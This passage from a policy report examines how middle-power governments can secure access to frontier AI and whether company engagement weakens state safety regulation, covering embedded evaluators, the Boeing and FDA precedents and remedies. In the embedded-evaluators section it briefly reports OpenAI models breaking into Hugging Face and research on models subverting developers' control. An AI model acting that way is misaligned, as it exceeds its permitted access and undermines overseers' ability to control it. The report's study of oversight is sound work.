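US law also makes it hard for a company to leave, as Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* explains. Moving controlled chips abroad counts as exporting them, even if the company keeps them, and the president can forbid it. If he declares an unusual threat from abroad, an emergency powers law also lets him block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, which could stop a company from transferring money or its models. He can take either step without a vote in Congress.

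A company could abandon its American assets and start again elsewhere, but it would still need chips from manufacturers that depend on American equipment and software. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, concludes that AI companies cannot credibly threaten to leave the United States to avoid regulation. They can more easily threaten to leave other markets, as OpenAI did with the European Union in 2023, because withdrawing a product does not require moving researchers.

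Leicht and Redwood Research disagree about what would happen if frontier AI companies moved abroad gradually. Redwood Research expects the US government to react strongly even if a company shifts its staff and data centres gradually. Leicht thinks allied democracies could attract a sizeable minority of the companies' computing and business if those countries presented this as investment in American technology and let Washington set some limits.

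American support for Stargate UAE suggests that Leicht is right about data centres, at least when the US government likes the deal. It is much weaker evidence about research teams or the training of new models, which Washington would probably guard more closely.

### Trading data centres for access

Leicht's main proposal for host countries would leave the companies in the United States. A country would offer land, power and quick permits for a large data centre, and the developer would guarantee access to its best models in return. In a June 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he suggested offering about a gigawatt within one to two years. The country's businesses would then get new models on the same terms as American businesses.

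The data centre would serve as collateral. If the developer broke its promise, the host could cut off the power, leaving the developer with an expensive building it could not use. Scaled up, the estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues implies that a one-gigawatt data centre would earn roughly $2 billion a month. If Washington tried to restrict access, the companies with money at stake would have a strong reason to lobby for an exemption.

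The proposal uses the ordinary obsolescing bargain to offset the reversed one. The host would come to depend more on the model, but the company would also have more to lose in the country. For this to work, the developer or a close partner has to bear the loss if the data centre closes. If a local landlord owns the centre, a government that cut it off might hurt the landlord more than the developer.

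Investors would also want protection from a host that threatened to cut the power because of an unrelated dispute. A contract could allow cutting the power only if the company withheld a model that was on sale in the United States. The host would lose some bargaining power, but the company would probably be more willing to build.

Leicht prefers agreements with companies to agreements with the US government, because the government can bring other disputes into the talks. A British-American technology deal stalled after Washington brought up food safety standards. However, companies have not been especially reliable either. OpenAI pulled back from its British Stargate project, citing copyright and energy prices, and Microsoft took over the Norwegian one. Leicht knew of no deal that guaranteed access when he gave the interview. Singapore, Kenya and Chile signed agreements that autumn, but the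 announced terms did not include such a guarantee.

Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, objected that the June order showed how little a company could do once Washington decided to intervene. Leicht replied that the order had not broken the principle of equal access, since Americans could not use Fable 5 either. Anthropic's response did cut off Americans too, but the order itself applied only to foreigners. A company that could check its customers' citizenship might have kept serving Americans, leaving foreign businesses with the disadvantage the deal is supposed to prevent.

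Leicht accepts that a data centre would do less to help a country get models restricted for security reasons. For those, the country would also have to meet American security standards, which would probably include limits on its ties with China. It could end up with better access to AI but less freedom in its foreign policy.

Few countries could offer enough computing power to make such a deal. Leicht estimated in *Datacenter Delusions* that the UAE might eventually host 5 to 10 per cent of the world's supply, while the EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's larger projects would together reach perhaps 2 per cent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think even a single-digit share could give a country influence if it could credibly threaten to take the computers offline. Bargaining with one developer that is short of chips should require a smaller share, but a gigawatt is far beyond what many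 small or poor countries could supply.

Several countries could pool their money and electricity for a shared data centre. Leicht points out that the host country would get most of the tax revenue and the immediate bargaining power, so the members would need to agree on how to share the benefits. They would also have to trust the host to cut off the electricity, and lose its own income, if the developer broke its promise to another member.

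## Does company engagement crowd out state capacity for safety regulation?

A country that gets access to frontier models still has to assess their safety, and the companies often offer to help with that too. Accepting their help could leave the state with less capacity than it would otherwise have built. Ministers may settle for a voluntary agreement instead of a law, and officials may rely on companies for information and training. Companies can also hire a government's experts, lobby over which risks the law covers, and pay private evaluators for work that a public laboratory might have done. The evidence on these five channels is very uneven.

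### Voluntary agreements in place of law

A minister can sign a memorandum with a company within weeks, while a bill can take a year or more and gives opponents many chances to stop it. Once a company is cooperating voluntarily, the bill may seem less urgent. Britain and Australia both signed such agreements while laws they had promised were still pending.

If company engagement were widely crowding out state capacity for safety regulation, many governments would have AI policies but few would have binding rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this pattern. The study covered laws, guidance, strategies and bills in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. It recorded who each provision applies to, what they are expected to do and whether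 the law compels them. Of the 382 relevant provisions identified in 101 documents, only 22 per cent are in binding law.

For testing and verification, the figure is six of 136 provisions. In the study's detailed count, two of the six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea, but only the EU provision appears in its abstract. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment and 30 for an independent assessor, with some offering a choice.

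Many of these governments have set up testing bodies without giving them enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues count 31 public bodies created specifically for AI. Four have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill.

This pattern is consistent with voluntary cooperation replacing law, but it has other possible causes. The survey covers public rules and policies, not company agreements, so it cannot show whether governments that signed such agreements ended up with weaker laws than those that did not. In Canada, an expert the researchers interviewed did not expect a general AI law because the government's priority was commercialisation. The expert added that Canada's voluntary code had little influence because the major frontier developers had not signed it. Canada therefore lacks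 a law even without those companies' participation in the code.

Rules that are not formally binding can also work better than their legal status suggests. The survey classes as enforceable 15 of the 21 provisions in the five guidance documents it covers for banks and other financial firms. If a bank ignores its supervisor's guidance, the supervisor will probably raise this at the next inspection. In Japan, according to another interviewee, companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", partly because they want government contracts. In both cases, though, the government already has some power over the company, usually much more than an AI institute has over a foreign developer with which it signs a memorandum.

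Kenya may soon provide a better test. Its AI bill would place assessment duties on providers, and later drafts should show whether those duties remain after the government's declaration with Anthropic.

### Information and training from companies

Officials who can ask a company how its model works have less reason to hire someone who could find out independently. Company-run training has a similar risk, since it will probably teach people to use the company's products and to think about their dangers as the company does.

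In August 2026 OpenAI offered $5 million in training, technical support and credits to bodies that oversee governments' use of AI for national security. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) also describes pilot tools for examining the records behind AI-assisted decisions. The oversight bodies would keep control of the evidence and findings, and the tools would work with other companies' models where feasible. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships acknowledge that the company is not an oversight body, but argue that it can help such bodies build technical understanding.

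The sum is half the annual budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre, so it could make a real difference to a few small offices. These offices supervise government agencies, so OpenAI would not be training its own regulator. However, a reviewer might use an OpenAI tool to investigate a bad decision caused by an OpenAI model, and the tool could have the same fault as the model. Checking a sample of cases by hand, or with another company's model, would reduce this risk.

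Some oversight offices probably had no money of their own for such training. A useful sign will be whether legislatures fund the work once the credits run out.

A related worry is "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that they come to dominate a regulator's decisions. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from US federal agencies. The study used language models to help extract and classify the sources each comment cited, and compared types of commenter while adjusting for comment length.

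Businesses cited less evidence than other organisations. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, while a university or civil society group cited nine or ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies. Industry may therefore make some of its better-documented arguments through them.

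Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. They note that companies have other routes, including lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. The number of sources in a comment is also a poor measure of their quality, and the business category includes companies that do not develop AI.

The result also does not rule out that companies gain influence by withholding information. A university can summarise published research on a type of model, but only the developer knows what happened during a particular training run. A regulator may depend more on a developer that shares few sources than on one that shares too many.

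### Competition for staff

Government testers do much the same work as companies' safety teams, but companies can usually pay more. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that almost 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. Brazil's government had earlier lost expertise in computer policy when several of the officials best able to question IBM left to run companies or represent them.

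Company diplomacy probably does little to cause governments' shortage of AI researchers. Frontier AI companies want good researchers whether or not they have a memorandum with the researchers' government, and ending the memorandum would not lower the salaries they offer. People also move from companies into government, including the former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff who lead Britain's AI Security Institute.

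Engagement may even help governments recruit. A specialist who joins a public laboratory with early access can study models that most academics never see, which partly makes up for lower pay. If the access ends, the laboratory may find it harder to keep its staff, and restoring access would not immediately bring back those who had left.

### Lobbying and the choice of risks to regulate

Before anyone drafts a law, companies can influence what a state is able to do by persuading officials that some risks matter more than others or that existing rules are adequate. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 17 AI policy experts how industry influences policy in the United States. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and information management in 9. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation,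 no regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily.

This early study is a good guide to how companies might gain influence, but it does not measure how much they have. Experts who study capture may be especially likely to see it, and most of the current American dispute over AI regulation took place after the interviews.

Lobbying has clearly increased. *AI's Political Impact* reports that the number of firms lobbying in the United States on AI-related issues nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025, while the number lobbying on immigration stayed fairly constant. But the AI-related figure is very broad. It combines firms that lobbied on science and technology, computing, or manufacturing, and counts a firm more than once if it lobbied on several of these. It could therefore include a manufacturer that never mentioned AI. The chapter also cites an investigation by Latin American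 journalists that documented nearly 3,000 lobbying actions across several economies between 2012 and 2025.

Companies can use safety research to argue against regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that they can use evaluations and alignment techniques, which aim to make models behave as intended, to steer officials towards voluntary standards that industry controls. A company that already tests its models thoroughly can argue that a law would add nothing. A law that requires companies to follow their own safety policies in effect lets them write much of the rule.

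Yew and Judge explain how this could happen but do not estimate how often it does. Their argument is also awkward for regulators, who need many of the same techniques. A government cannot require a test that nobody has developed, and companies have developed some of the best ones. Adopting a company's test is reasonable as long as the regulator can change it, run it independently and decide what counts as failure. Few governments can do all this yet. Schwab and colleagues found that most rules that name a type of test do not set a threshold for passing it.

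A more basic objection is that new AI regulation may help the largest companies. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that big technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them, because they are well organised and have a lot at stake, while the public's interest is spread across many people. Complicated rules can also keep out smaller competitors. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm and the prohibition of fraud, which courts can adapt to new technology.

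The concern about large companies is fair, particularly where rules are expensive to follow. But general law mostly acts after someone has been harmed, and if the main danger is a rare but very serious accident, a court case could come far too late. General law also does not give a public tester the right to examine an unreleased model. The objection is stronger against detailed licensing rules than against a narrow power to inspect models.

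Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist whom Tran and colleagues cite, has argued that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself prove that the group captured the regulator. The group may have had a good argument, or officials may have already held the same view.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have since made arrangements with private organisations.

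| Evaluator | Company | Agreed work |
|---|---|---|
| METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models | Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access assess risks |
| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic | Tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
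| METR | OpenAI | A search for misbehaviour in one very large training run, and a planned test of OpenAI's monitoring |
| Transluce | OpenAI | A six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The case for working inside a company is strong. Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the failure that led OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone would also miss risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model.

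METR has already uncovered useful information about one of Anthropic's public claims. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used figures in that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". However, much of the evidence behind METR's assessment was redacted, so readers had to take much of it on trust.

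METR staff have since gained closer access, with company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, although Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. It would rather let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

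Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges objects in particular to Amodei's comparison with supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors get their authority from the state, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

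Accenture's independence can also be doubted because a harsh assessment of Claude could hurt its own sales. In December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude, and about 30,000 of its staff were to receive training on the model, according to Anthropic (2025). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic also pays Accenture for the evaluations, but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better.

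Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). At that minimum, each would spend an average of $200 million a year, or 20 times CAISSI's budget. The money could train many new evaluators, but it could also make existing ones too expensive for governments. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

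OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to do so.

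NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He regards Goodfire's part as closer to contract work than independent scrutiny because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the project as a short pilot that reviews a particular set of tests.

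None of this shows that private evaluators have replaced public ones. Most countries had no public testers inside these companies to replace, and Britain's institute has continued its own work. The danger is that a government with a small testing budget will decide that Anthropic's or OpenAI's arrangements make it unnecessary to expand its own testing.

### What happened when Boeing certified its own aircraft

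Aviation regulators have a much longer record of letting companies check their own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do it. For decades the FAA chose these employees and they reported to its engineers. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to its managers.

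When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to the company. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its own representatives.

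The FAA had the legal authority to take back any of the work it had delegated, but too few of its staff understood the system well enough to see that it should. Engineers learn to judge designs partly by checking them, so an agency that delegates most of the checking can gradually lose the ability to supervise it.

Delegation was not the only cause. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and they might have misled a better-staffed agency too. American air travel had also become very safe during decades of delegation. The case is therefore a warning about delegating without keeping enough expertise to check the results. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over who could act as its representative and by restricting delegation for critical design features.

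Most AI regulators have less expertise to lose than the FAA, but they also lack its authority to take the work back. If a company ends an evaluator's contract, the state may have no right to send someone else.

### When engagement builds capacity

Voluntary access gave Britain's institute skills and evidence it would have struggled to get alone. A government that knows how to test a model can also write better laws about testing. On this view, building testing bodies before imposing duties, as Schwab and colleagues found that states do, could be a sensible first step.

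Private evaluators might help in the same way. If METR or Apollo works out which internal records reveal a problem, a regulator can ask every developer for those records. Staff at these evaluators could also take that experience into government jobs. Amodei wants US law to require evaluators like these.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is perhaps the best example of an agency that used industry money to grow. In the early 1990s, drug companies often waited two years or more for a decision on a new medicine because the agency had too few reviewers. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more staff, in return for meeting review deadlines. The fees now pay for roughly two thirds of its work on human medicines.

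Researchers disagree about how faster drug reviews affected safety. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. This suggests that reviewers sometimes rushed, although FDA staff disputed the data and analysis. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper estimate of the years lost to drugs later withdrawn was about 56,000.

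Companies also gained influence over the agency's priorities. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with industry every five years. In the programme's first decade, the agency could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, so industry money built up drug review, the work companies most wanted to speed up.

Before the FDA charged any fees, it could already block the sale of new medicines in the United States, so companies had good reason to pay for faster decisions. Most AI testing bodies cannot stop a release, and a company has much less reason to fund a laboratory whose findings it can ignore. Fees might therefore not strengthen these bodies as much as they strengthened the FDA.

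### Which channels the evidence supports

Of the five, lobbying is the best supported by evidence. Companies openly sought changes to AI laws and sometimes got them, as when New York removed its ban on releasing dangerously risky models. This weakened the state's legal authority, but not necessarily its expertise or budget. OpenAI has asked for more funding for federal testers.

Governments could plausibly come to rely on private evaluators, and the Boeing case shows how serious the effects can be. It is too early to tell whether this is happening in AI, because the main embedded arrangements are only weeks old. To show displacement, there would have to be a cut to a public testing budget, with officials citing the private evaluators as the reason. Governments could also plausibly come to rely on companies for information and training, but nobody has compared similar agencies with and without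 a company's help.

The claim that voluntary agreements replace law is hard to test, because Britain and Australia had their own reasons for delay and there is no closely matched country that refused to sign. Schwab and colleagues have published much of their data, so other researchers could add the dates of company agreements and check whether governments that signed were then slower to pass binding rules. With only twenty jurisdictions, the result would be suggestive at best.

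Competition for staff is well documented, and it limits what governments can do. But it would continue without the agreements, so it does not show that company engagement is the cause of those limits.

The evidence that company engagement builds state capacity also has gaps. Britain's testers clearly gained skills from voluntary access, but Parliament might have passed a law sooner without it. So far, governments have gained expertise from company cooperation more readily than they have gained legal power.

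### Remedies

A legal right of access like the EU's would best protect testers if a company changed its mind. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many gaps in their own laws before they agree internationally on which abilities to prohibit. But such a law would have limited force over a company that does not sell the model in the country.

Smaller countries could start with businesses they already supervise. The UAE's central bank, for example, expects licensed financial institutions to have qualified external reviewers assess the cybersecurity of outside AI suppliers every year. A similar rule could require banks or hospitals to use only models that an approved evaluator has tested for other risks. This would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate, although it would not cover models they keep for internal use.

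Governments could also regulate the private evaluators. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Accreditation would be more valuable if the regulator chose each company's auditor, required a minimum level of access and received the full report, including anything redacted from the public version. The regulator would still need enough staff to repeat some of the tests, or it could become unable to check the work it delegates, as the FAA did.

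Better pay would help a government laboratory keep its testers. Suppose it has 40, and each needs six months of training before doing useful work. If they stay for two years on average, training takes a quarter of their time, leaving the equivalent of 30 working testers. If they stay for five years, the laboratory has the equivalent of 36, and could raise pay by up to 20 per cent without spending more per working tester. A government that wants specialists probably has to exempt them from ordinary civil service pay scales. Matching the highest industry salaries would be much harder to justify, so early access to models and interesting research will remain part of the appeal.

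A compulsory levy could pay for the staff. A charge of 0.1 per cent on a company with $40 billion in annual revenue would raise $40 million, four times CAISSI's budget. The FDA's experience suggests that legislators should fix the rate themselves and let the agency spend the money on whatever risks it considers most serious. The American drug-fee law lets the FDA collect fees only if Congress keeps public funding for the agency above a set level. An AI levy would need a similar condition to stop ministers from using it to replace public money.

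Sharing the work would help countries that could not afford a good laboratory alone. Ten governments contributing $5 million each could run one with a $50 million budget, and a developer would have to answer one set of questions instead of ten. They could build on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A shared body could also combine incident reports. Schwab and colleagues found no rule in any of the twenty jurisdictions that requires anyone to combine reports across different companies' models, so a fault that looks minor in each country might escape notice.

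The members would have to agree on which tests to run, what counts as passing and who may see the results. They might also all lose access if the US government asked American companies to withhold a model. But ten governments complaining together would be harder to ignore than one, especially if each could legally keep an untested model off its market.
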